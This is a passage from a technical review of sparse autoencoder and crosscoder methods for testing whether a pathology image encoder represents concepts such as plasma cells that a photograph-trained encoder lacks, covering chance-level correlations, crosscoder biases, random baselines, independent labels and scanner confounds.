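| 500 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Increasing the dictionary from 3,072 to 20,480 features raises the chance level by only 11 percent, because $n$ appears inside a logarithm, while reducing the number of samples from 500 to 50 more than triples it. Having few independent slides therefore raises the chance level much more than having a wide dictionary.

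The formula is only a guide. It gives somewhat high values for normally distributed data, and similar features count as fewer than $n$ independent ones. But SAE features are far from normally distributed. If a feature is active on only one slide, and that slide happens to have by far the most plasma cells, the correlation can be close to 1. Shuffling the counts between slides and repeating the search gives a more reliable chance level.

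Tiles from one slide aren't independent samples. Suppose that each slide has $m$ tiles, that two tiles from one slide have a correlation of $\rho_f$ in the feature's activation, and that they have a correlation of $\rho_c$ in the cell count. The effective number of samples is then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho_f\rho_c}$$

If 50 slides have 1,000 tiles each and both correlations are 0.5, the 50,000 tiles provide only about as much information as 200 independent ones. The chance level for 3,072 features is then 0.28. A researcher who treated all the tiles as independent would calculate it as 0.02, and could report a correlation of 0.25 as a discovery.

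This problem does not affect Le and colleagues' main result. Their TCGA set has 1,932 slides, so even if every tile on a slide were identical, the chance level would be about 0.09. PLUTO's correlations of 0.70 for plasma cells and 0.21 for fibroblasts are both far above that. However, the slides come from only three organs, so a feature that merely responded to lung tissue would correlate with any cell type that is more common in the lung. Computing the correlations within each organ would help rule this out.

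### A recipe and the results to report

1. Divide the slides into training, validation and test sets by patient, using slides that neither encoder has seen. Give both SAEs the same tiles in the same order, with extra tiles for rare cell types.
2. Centre each encoder's embeddings and rescale them to the same average squared length.
3. Train SAEs on several layers, with both CLS and square vectors, at two or more widths and at several values of $k$, such as 16, 32, 64 and 128. Search the same settings for both encoders.
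4. Choose the settings for each encoder on the validation slides, then train at least five SAEs with different seeds, plus a few archetypal ones.
5. In each SAE, choose the best feature for each cell type on the validation slides and score it once on the test slides. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole patients, not tiles.

If all five of PLUTO's SAEs had a good plasma-cell feature and none of DINO's did, at similar explained variance and for every value of $k$, the dictionaries would be unlikely to explain the difference. If two of DINO's five SAEs had such a feature, the claim that DINO lacks it would be wrong, though PLUTO might still represent plasma cells more reliably.

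| Result to report for each encoder | What it makes it possible to check |
|---|---|
| Explained variance and average number of active features | Whether one SAE was sparser or discarded more |
| Number of common, rare and dead features on the test slides | Whether the searches had similar numbers of candidates |
| Test correlation of the chosen feature, for every seed | Whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs |
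| Share of features that recur across seeds | How much weight one missing feature can bear |
| Number of patients and slides, and the best correlation with shuffled counts | How high a correlation chance alone could produce |
| Linear probe scores on the embedding and on its reconstruction | Whether the encoder lacks the information or the SAE discarded it |

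## One dictionary for both models, and concepts that only seem unique

The alternative to separate dictionaries is to train one dictionary on both encoders and look for features that only one encoder uses. But joint training can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model, or hide one that is exclusive.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on three encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learned from captioned images) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each encoder has its own encoding weights and directions, but all three share the same feature numbering, so feature 500 should represent the same concept in each.

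Each training step picks one encoder $i$ at random and turns its embeddings $A^{(i)}$ into TopK activations $Z^{(i)}$. These activations then have to reconstruct the embeddings of all $M$ encoders, each through its own directions $D^{(j)}$:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\rVert$$

Activations computed from SigLIP must therefore reconstruct DINOv2's embeddings too, which rewards features that respond to the same thing in every encoder.

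To find out how widely a feature is shared, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how many squares of the ImageNet validation images it fires on when each encoder supplies the activations. Dividing by the total gives each encoder's share $p_i$ of the firings, and the firing entropy is

$$\text{FE}=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

The firing entropy is 1 if a feature fires equally often in all the encoders and 0 if it fires in only one. A feature that fires equally often in two of three encoders and never in the third has an entropy of log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The measured entropies cluster around 1 and 0.6. More than 1,000 features are at 1, and the cluster near 0.6 suggests features that fire mostly in two of the three encoders. Very few features are below 0.2.

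Entropy depends only on how often a feature fires in each encoder, not on which squares it fires on. Suppose a feature fires on 500 squares with plasma cells in a tissue encoder and on 500 squares with folded tissue in a photograph encoder. Its entropy is 1, although it never fires on the same square in both. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured co-firing, the share of a feature's firings in one encoder that occur on squares where it fires in all three encoders. This was only 27 percent for DINOv2, 33 percent for the supervised transformer and 34 percent for SigLIP. Among the hundred or so features that contribute most to the reconstruction, it was mostly 50 to 80 percent.

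### Concepts found only in DINOv2 or only in SigLIP

Some low-entropy features fire only in DINOv2. They respond to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, the top faces of boxes and the brims of domes. Features that fire only in SigLIP tend to respond to both a thing and its written form. One responds to star shapes and the word "star", and another to musical instruments and printed notes.

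Thasarathan and colleagues attribute the DINOv2 features to its training on different crops and hidden squares, and the SigLIP features to its training on captions. Both explanations are plausible, but the encoders were also trained on different images, which could explain the features too.

The small number of exclusive features is weak evidence that the encoders represent images similarly, because the loss discourages exclusive features. A fully shared feature reduces all three errors at every training step, while a feature that only DINOv2 uses reduces one error, and only in the one-third of steps when DINOv2 supplies the activations.

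Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the joint dictionary with an SAE trained on each encoder alone. Between 23 percent (SigLIP) and 38 percent (the supervised transformer) of the joint features had a counterpart in the separate SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But their baseline was random vectors, not a second SAE with a different seed. Ordinary SAEs differ a good deal from seed to seed, so some of the mismatch would probably occur without joint training.

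*SPARC* shows how much the number of exclusive features depends on the sparsity rule. It compares dictionaries trained on a DINO encoder and on CLIP's image and text encoders. In a universal SAE, 51 percent of the features were active in one or two of these encoders and dead in the rest. *SPARC* instead uses Global TopK, which adds up each feature's scores across the encoders and keeps the same $k$ features, those with the highest totals, for every encoder. This reduced the share of partly dead features to zero.

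This helps describe several encoders in the same terms, and *SPARC*'s measure of how well concepts align rose from 0.22 to 0.80. But it is poorly suited to finding a plasma-cell feature that only a tissue encoder has, because the rule forces all the encoders to use the same features. Each encoder still has its own activation strengths, so the method could show that one responds to plasma cells more strongly than another.

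### Crosscoders and the relative decoder norm

A crosscoder computes a single activation for each feature from both models at once. For a tissue encoder $A$ and a photograph encoder $B$, with embeddings $x^A$ and $x^B$ of the same tile, the activation of feature $j$ is

$$f_j=\text{ReLU}\big(e_j^A\cdot x^A+e_j^B\cdot x^B+b_j\big)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $e_j^A$, $e_j^B$ and $b_j$ are learned. Each model then has its own directions for the reconstruction:

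$$\hat x^A=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^A+b^A,\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^B+b^B$$

Because the two models share one activation, nobody can count their firings separately. What can differ is the length, or norm, of the two directions. If $d_j^B$ has length zero, feature $j$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the photograph encoder. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, summarise the difference as

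$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert-\lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A\rVert,\lVert d_j^B\rVert)}\right)$$

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a simpler ratio:

$$R_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert}$$

Both give 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for a feature that serves only $A$, but they differ in between.

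| Length in A | Length in B | Δ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues classify a feature as exclusive to $A$ if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, which means its direction in $B$ is at most a fifth as long as in $A$. They classify a feature as shared if $\Delta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. These lengths depend on the scale of the embeddings, so every concept will seem stronger in an encoder whose embeddings have larger values unless the researcher rescales them first.

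### How an L1 penalty makes shared features look exclusive

Minder and colleagues studied language models, mainly the base version of Gemma 2 2B and the chat version that Google made by training it further to hold conversations. Earlier crosscoders of this kind had found many features with no direction in the base model, and researchers had taken them for concepts that the chat training introduced. Minder and colleagues traced many of them to the L1 penalty, which in a crosscoder is

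$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^A\rVert+\lVert d_j^B\rVert\big)$$

Penalising the sum of the two lengths pushes small directions to zero. If $d_j^A$ has length 1, giving $d_j^B$ a length of 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two embeddings joined end to end would instead penalise the length of the joined direction, which rises by only 0.005.

One result is what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose plasma cells add 2.0 to the tissue encoder's embedding along one direction and 0.8 to the photograph encoder's, the feature's activation is 1 on every tile with plasma cells, and $\lambda$ is 2. With squared error, the loss for a signal of size $s$ and a direction of length $d$ is $(s-d)^2+2d$, which is smallest at $d=s-1$, or at $d=0$ if $s$ is less than 1. The tissue encoder's direction therefore gets a length of 1.0 and the photograph encoder's gets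 a length of zero. The true lengths would give $\Delta=0.8$, but the crosscoder gives 1, and the photograph encoder's plasma-cell signal ends up in its reconstruction error.

The other mechanism, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared plasma-cell feature with a length of 1 in each model incurs a penalty of $1+1=2$. The crosscoder could instead learn two features that fire on the same tiles, one with length 1 in the tissue encoder and 0 in the photograph encoder, and the other with these lengths swapped. The reconstruction is identical and the total penalty is again 2, so both solutions have the same loss. In the second solution, however, each encoder appears to have its own exclusive plasma-cell feature.

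If the two models detect a concept on partly different inputs, splitting it into two exclusive features even has an advantage. Suppose the tissue encoder detects plasma cells on tiles 1 and 2, and the photograph encoder detects them on tiles 2 and 3. An accurate description needs three features, a shared one for tile 2 and an exclusive one for each of the other tiles. Two exclusive features, one per model, achieve the same loss and leave room in the dictionary for another feature.

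Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma, where 109 pairs of features, each with one "chat-only" and one "base-only" feature, had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the chat and base models often represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

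### A scaling test for false exclusives

To expose such features, Minder and colleagues take the direction of a supposedly exclusive feature in $A$ and ask how much of it they need to explain $B$. For inputs $i=1,\dots,n$ they find

$$\beta_j^B=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert \beta f_{j,i}\,d_j^A-x_i^B\big\rVert^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^A$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^B/\beta_j^A$. A ratio near 0 means the feature explains almost nothing in $B$, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

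To identify the cause, Minder and colleagues apply the test separately to the reconstruction and to its error, the part of the activation it leaves out. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in $B$'s error. In the example, the other features leave 2.0 unexplained in the tissue encoder and 0.8 in the photograph encoder, so if the direction is the same in both, the ratio is 0.4. With latent decoupling, the concept is in $B$'s reconstruction because another feature supplies it. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as truly specific to one model only if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

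They then compared L1 crosscoders with BatchTopK ones on five pairs of language models. The table shows how many features seem exclusive to the version with further training ($\Delta$ of at least 0.9) and how many of those are not actually exclusive (scaling ratio above 0.6).

| Pair of models | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
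| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

The medical pair is the closest of these to domain pretraining. With an L1 crosscoder alone, a researcher could have reported 246 concepts as added by medical training, although 235 of them were also present in the general model. The BatchTopK crosscoder's count of zero doesn't prove that medical training added nothing, because 13 of its features had a scaling ratio below 0.2, although none reached a $\Delta$ of 0.9.

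BatchTopK has no penalty on length, so it doesn't push small but useful directions to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the pair would take up two of the limited number of active places on a tile instead of one.

Minder and colleagues also measured how the features affect the output. They added features from the chat model to the base model's internal vectors, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. Over the first few words of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, a high $\Delta$ did not identify the features that mattered, but the scaling test did. This is good evidence that the scaling test picks out real differences between the models.

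### The opposite bias: exclusive features that go missing

BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared features, because it selects features by their combined value to both models. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting active features separately for each model. This produced more features that appeared exclusive to one model, but the extra ones showed latent decoupling, and the number of truly exclusive features did not increase.

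Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the bias serious enough to change the architecture. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training: features only model $A$ can use, features only $B$ can use, and shared features. An $A$ feature has a direction of exactly zero length in $B$, and errors in $B$ do not affect it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Standard crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. The dedicated version learned them sooner and recovered more of them, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in a part of the dictionary reserved for one model. They accept this because they want to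 screen models for safety problems, where missing a difference is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm is worse when the question is whether photograph-trained models lack a concept, because it could wrongly suggest that they do.

They then compared two language models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Even the 500 features of a standard crosscoder that leaned most towards Llama had an average $R$ of 0.89, so most of them still had some length in Qwen. The dedicated version found a Qwen feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the first. Across five runs with different seeds or sizes of the exclusive parts, the first feature appeared every time and the second appeared four times.

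In this design, the researcher sets the number of exclusive features in advance and training fills those slots with whatever helps the reconstruction, so the number is not a finding. Most of the exclusive features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They also point out that an exclusive feature shows a difference in representation, not necessarily in knowledge. Llama may well know the Party's positions even though it lacks a direction for them like the one in Qwen.

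Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati also conclude in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) that the standard objective overstates sharing. They trained two small language models from scratch on the same text. One was dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every word, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each word through only a few of its sub-networks. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular.

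The cosine similarity is weak evidence about PLUTO and DINO because they were trained from different starting weights. Nothing makes such models use the same axes, so a concept that both represent well can have unrelated directions in the two models. The measure is informative for a base model and its chat version because the chat version started from the base model's weights.

Chaudhari and colleagues then reserved part of the dictionary for features with the same direction in both models, and used BatchTopK for sparsity. They counted 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared. Their cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 were loose, since a "dense-only" feature with a $\Delta$ of 0.7 still has a direction in the mixture of experts that is 60 percent as long as its direction in the dense model. Forcing features to share a direction also has the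 same problem with axes as the cosine similarities, so the counts are a rough guide at best.

### Running the test on tissue images

All of this crosscoder evidence comes from language models. Thasarathan and colleagues studied vision models, as did *SPARC*, but neither studied domain-specific models. None of these papers trains a shared dictionary on both a domain-specific model and a natural-image model, so the existing claims about plasma cells rest on separate dictionaries.

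To run the test, a pathology group would pass the same tissue tiles through PLUTO and DINO and train the crosscoder on the pairs of embeddings. Whole-tile embeddings are simplest to use because each encoder produces one vector per tile. If the group uses vectors for single squares instead, it also has to line up the two encoders' grids. Thasarathan and colleagues did this by resampling DINOv2's vectors to match squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and they dropped the CLS vectors because SigLIP has none.

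Rescaling matters more here than for separate dictionaries because the two encoders share a limited set of features. Thasarathan and colleagues standardised each model's embeddings using 1,000 random samples. This may not be enough when the embeddings have different numbers of dimensions. If every dimension has a variance of 1, Virchow's 2,560 dimensions contribute more than three times as much to the joint error as CLIP's 768, and the dictionary will favour Virchow's concepts. Scaling both models' embeddings to the same average squared length avoids this.

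It would be sensible to train both a standard BatchTopK crosscoder and a dedicated-feature one, with several seeds each. The two have opposite biases, so a plasma-cell feature would be a good candidate for a PLUTO-specific concept if it leans strongly towards PLUTO in the first and also appears among PLUTO's reserved features in the second.

The candidate then has to pass a version of the scaling test, but the original won't work, because it looks for PLUTO's direction in DINO's embedding. A simple substitute is to let each encoder have its own best direction. With activations $f_i$ and DINO embeddings $x_i^B$ on tiles that played no part in training, that direction is

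$$u^B=\frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(x_i^B-\bar x^B)}{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2}$$

where the bars mark averages. The same formula gives $u^A$ for PLUTO, and the ratio of the two lengths takes the place of $\nu$. One of PLUTO's reserved features is best for this, because its activation depends on PLUTO's embedding alone. If $u^B$ is nearly as long as $u^A$, DINO's embedding changes with the feature almost as much as PLUTO's does, and the feature isn't exclusive in any useful sense.

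A long $u^B$ could also reflect inflammation in general, which the group can check by repeating the calculation among tiles with similar lymphocyte counts. A short $u^B$ isn't conclusive either, because a linear probe might still detect the signal.

Finally, the group needs to know how many exclusive features appear when both models are trained on the same images. It could find out by comparing two tissue encoders trained on the same slides with different seeds. Suppose a BatchTopK crosscoder found 60 features exclusive to PLUTO in the comparison with DINO, and 50 exclusive to one of the two tissue encoders (both numbers are invented). The difference in training images would then explain few of the 60.

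## Checking that a concept is real: random baselines, outside labels and interventions

A feature that correlates with plasma-cell counts may not represent plasma cells, even if it appears in PLUTO's dictionaries and never in DINO's. The correlation could come from simple colour, errors in the counts, or differences between hospitals. Researchers can check for these by repeating the search on a random baseline, using labels from an independent source, and changing the feature or the image to see what happens.

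### Untrained networks with interpretable features

An SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing can still find features that are easy to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version replaced all the trained weights with random noise of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained vectors for the input words and randomised everything else. A third was the model before any training. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every word, so that no word had a consistent vector.

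They scored 100 features from each SAE automatically. The language model Llama 3.1 70B generated an explanation of each feature from passages that activate it. It then used the explanation to classify whether the marked words in a passage were the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained and random scores differed more in small models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

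A short calculation helps to explain this. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change, but the sparse activations $z$ stay the same, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear layers preserve or even add to this kind of structure.

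The features themselves did differ between the trained and random models. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to explain. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation over words. This entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and could still be explained accurately.

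For tissue, the equivalent of a single-word feature is probably one that responds to a colour or a simple texture. Lymphocytes are small, dark and often packed together, so a feature for "a lot of purple" would correlate with their number. Le and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 with lymphocytes in PLUTO's fifth layer, where features mostly followed colour. An untrained encoder might not do much worse. Plasma cells are harder to recognise by colour alone. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, so the random baseline can be low when a concept isn't already a simple pattern in the input.

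### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and instead randomised part of the SAE, using three baselines. The first fixes the dictionary directions at random values and trains only the encoding weights. The second fixes the encoding weights at random values and trains the directions, so chance determines what each feature responds to, apart from its threshold. The third trains the directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

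Their main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of text. These are the headline results:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

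These results cast doubt on the scores, but the baselines are less random than they sound, because training still adjusts part of the SAE in all three. The third also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it and still be within the limit, which is far closer than chance would bring it in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because they had noticed that trained directions stay near their starting points while the loss falls. If that is common, it would also help explain why SAEs with different seeds learn such different dictionaries.

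They also tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional embeddings made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features. The other three types, including BatchTopK, recovered 7 to 9 percent, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary covers rare cell types.

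### What each baseline rules out

Each baseline makes a different part of the procedure random, and so answers a different question.

| Baseline | What is random | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | The encoder's weights | The images and the architecture are enough to produce the feature |
| Random dictionary | The SAE's directions or encoding weights | The encoder's embeddings are enough, and SAE training adds little |
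| Shuffled labels | Which cell count belongs to which slide | A search through thousands of features finds such a match by chance |
| Noise as input | The images | The scoring method gives high scores to anything |

Suppose the best plasma-cell correlation is 0.70 for PLUTO, 0.35 for DINO and 0.33 for an untrained network of the same design (the last two are invented). DINO's training on photographs would have added almost nothing, which would support Le and colleagues' claim. If the untrained network reached only 0.10, DINO would have learned something relevant to plasma cells from photographs, though less than PLUTO learned from tissue. If a random dictionary on PLUTO reached 0.68, the difference between the encoders would remain, but almost any large set of directions in PLUTO's embeddings would include one that correlates with plasma cells.

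The untrained encoder needs its own SAE, trained in the same way as the others. Two kinds of untrained encoder are worth using, because Heap and colleagues found that models with noise matched to the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than models saved before training did. The radiology comparison of BiomedParse and DINOv3 includes an untrained BiomedParse.

### Labels from pathologists and from other models

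The most direct way to name a feature is to show a pathologist the tiles that activate it most. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did this with two pathologists in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a June 2026 preprint. Their method, PICASSO, trains an SAE on the tissue encoder Virchow2. For some features, the top tiles obviously shared a theme, such as dense sheets of lymphocytes or glands filled with colloid. When the tiles were not enough, the pathologists also looked at generated images in which the feature grew stronger step by step.

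The two pathologists confirmed that the features matched recognisable tissue patterns, but the main text doesn't report how often they agreed, or how many of the roughly 10,000 regularly active features had a clear name. People are good at finding a theme in any ten pictures, so a stricter test would ask a pathologist to name a feature from some tiles and then predict which new tiles activate it. Mixing unlabelled features from PLUTO, DINO and an untrained encoder would prevent the pathologist's expectations from favouring one of them.

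In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated a prediction test like this for photographs. One model writes a caption for each part of an image. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature and proposes an explanation. The same model or another language model then uses the explanation to predict the activations on five more such images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They checked the method in a user study. Standard SAE measures, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and how similar the dictionary directions are to each other, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. A study that reports only those measures therefore gives little evidence that its features are interpretable.

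On tissue, this score would depend heavily on the captions. A general captioning model might describe both plasma cells and lymphocytes as purple dots, so even a perfect plasma-cell feature would get a poor score. A captioning model trained on pathology could instead inflate the scores of tissue encoders, because it might recognise exactly the things they learn.

Le and colleagues' cell counts have a similar problem, because they come from PathExplore, a model from the company that built PLUTO. Ordinary mistakes in the counts matter less than one might expect. If the errors are unrelated to the feature, then

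$$r(\text{feature, model's count}) = r(\text{feature, true count}) \times r(\text{true count, model's count})$$

If the model's counts correlate at 0.9 with the true counts, a feature with a true correlation of 0.78 has a measured correlation of 0.70, and a feature with a true correlation of 0.40 has a measured correlation of 0.36. Both shrink by the same factor, so errors of this kind can't create a gap between encoders.

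Errors that PathExplore and PLUTO share can raise PLUTO's correlation without raising DINO's. For example, PathExplore might count certain lymphocytes as plasma cells, and PLUTO's feature might also respond to those lymphocytes, perhaps because both models learned from similar slides. Pathologists could test whether this matters by counting plasma cells by hand in a few hundred tiles, without seeing either model's output.

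### Concept annotations and several features per concept

Outside medicine, some image collections already have detailed human labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses such collections, including bird photographs with labels such as "striped belly", to score SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2. It treats each feature as either on or off for an image and compares it with the label using an F1 score.

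Their method also allows a group of features to represent one concept, and counts the group as active if any feature in it is active. It picks the feature that best matches the label, removes the images that this feature accounts for, and looks for another feature that matches the rest. It stops when adding a feature no longer improves the group's F1 score.

Suppose 10 of 100 tiles contain plasma cells. Feature A is active on six of them and on no other tile, so its F1 is 0.75. Feature B is active on the remaining four and on one tile without plasma cells, so its F1 is 0.53. Together they cover all ten tiles with one false positive, for an F1 of 0.95. A comparison that uses only the best single feature, like the one by Le and colleagues, would give this encoder a score of 0.75, even though two easily named features together describe the concept almost perfectly.

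Combining features also raises the score that chance can produce. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets with the same matching procedure. They report that, of the measures they tested, only theirs reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. This is encouraging, but because the baseline randomises only the SAE, it would not show whether an untrained encoder would pass on the same concept from the image.

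### Molecular measurements

Gene expression is a more independent reference because it comes from a chemical measurement of the tissue, not from someone's reading of the image. Kim and colleagues used spatial transcriptomics, which measures the activity of many genes at each spot on a slide. They compared features with gene activity at 18,582 spots in lymph nodes to which breast cancer had spread. A feature that the pathologists had linked to tumour cells correlated most strongly with the activity of the gene PIGR, at 0.49. PIGR helps carry antibodies across epithelium, the kind of tissue from which breast cancer grows.

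This fits the pathologists' reading but is not very specific. A healthy lymph node contains no epithelium, so a feature for almost any visible property of the tumour would correlate with an epithelial gene. The 18,582 spots came from only four patients, so they provide much weaker evidence than that many independent samples would. Vilars and colleagues use gene expression more systematically, to compare eleven encoders.

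Molecular labels have errors too. A spot can contain several cells, and a cell can be present while its marker gene is barely active. But these errors are unlikely to resemble an image model's, so gene expression is a good check on PathExplore's counts.

### Stain, scanner and hospital

Independent labels do not remove confounding. Suppose one hospital stains its slides darker than another and also treats more inflamed tumours. A feature that measures only stain darkness will then correlate with the true number of plasma cells.

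The effect can be large. In an invented example, two hospitals supply equal numbers of tiles. The average plasma-cell count is 10 at one and 2 at the other, with a standard deviation of 4 within each. A stain feature averages 1.0 at the first hospital and 0.2 at the second, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and within each hospital it is unrelated to the count. Over all the tiles, the correlation is

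$$r=\frac{4\times0.4}{\sqrt{16+16}\,\sqrt{0.16+0.04}}\approx0.63$$

This happens to equal the correlation of PLUTO's lymphocyte feature, even though the invented feature carries no information about cells. The invented feature's correlation would be zero if computed separately within each hospital.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, looked for features of this kind in the tissue encoder H0-mini. They scanned each of 8,141 small cores of prostate tissue on two scanners. Because both scans show the same tissue, any systematic difference between them comes from the scanner. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on the embeddings of both scans, then trained a linear classifier to predict the scanner from those features. The features with the largest positive weights were the most typical of the second scanner.

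They then set some of these features to zero and trained another classifier, using only images from the first scanner, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They tested it on images from both scanners and on four sets of images that differed in other ways, none of which was used in training. The scores are AUC in percent.

| Test images | Original embedding | All SAE features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
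|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Second scanner | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Core from another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Very thin slices | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Very thick slices | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Much longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |

Removing scanner features helped only slightly. The average for the four unseen sets was about 7 points below the average for the two scanners, and the best version recovered less than one point of that gap. That version removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features, the best of 13 numbers tried on these same test sets. Part of the gain may come from using fewer features, whichever ones are removed, and the prediction results include no comparison with removing 3,500 features at random.

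Witte and colleagues have better evidence that the features they identified contained the scanner information. They counted how many of each image's 20 nearest neighbours in the embedding space shared its relapse outcome and how many shared its scanner or preparation. Removing the scanner features raised the first count relative to the second, while removing the same number of random features made little difference until that number reached about 1,000.

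Many of the scanner features also responded to the same areas of tissue on both scans, so they seem to be tissue features whose strength depends on the scanner. A plasma-cell feature could behave the same way. It might pick out the right cells on every slide but give higher values at one hospital than at another, which would distort a correlation computed across all hospitals.

All the cores came from one hospital's collection, so the study tested scanners and tissue preparation but not differences between hospitals. To test for those, a pathology group could choose the plasma-cell feature using slides from some hospitals and compute its correlation separately within each of the others. Pooling the held-out hospitals would not be enough, because those with darker stain might also have more inflamed tissue. Scanning a few hundred slides on two scanners would show how much each feature's activation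 depends on the scanner. PLUTO and DINO should both go through these tests, because an encoder trained on photographs can respond to stain colour just as easily.

### Removing or amplifying a feature

The checks so far are about correlation. An intervention changes the feature itself and measures what happens to a prediction. If feature $j$ has direction $d_j$, changing its activation from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ changes the reconstructed embedding to

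$$\hat x'=\hat x+(z_j'-z_j)\,d_j$$

Setting $z_j'$ to zero removes the feature, and a higher value amplifies it. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ takes the embedding as input, its score changes by $(z_j'-z_j)\,w\cdot d_j$. This change depends on how well the direction $d_j$ lines up with $w$, not on whether the feature's name is right. An intervention is therefore evidence about the concept only if we use the name to predict a particular result beforehand.

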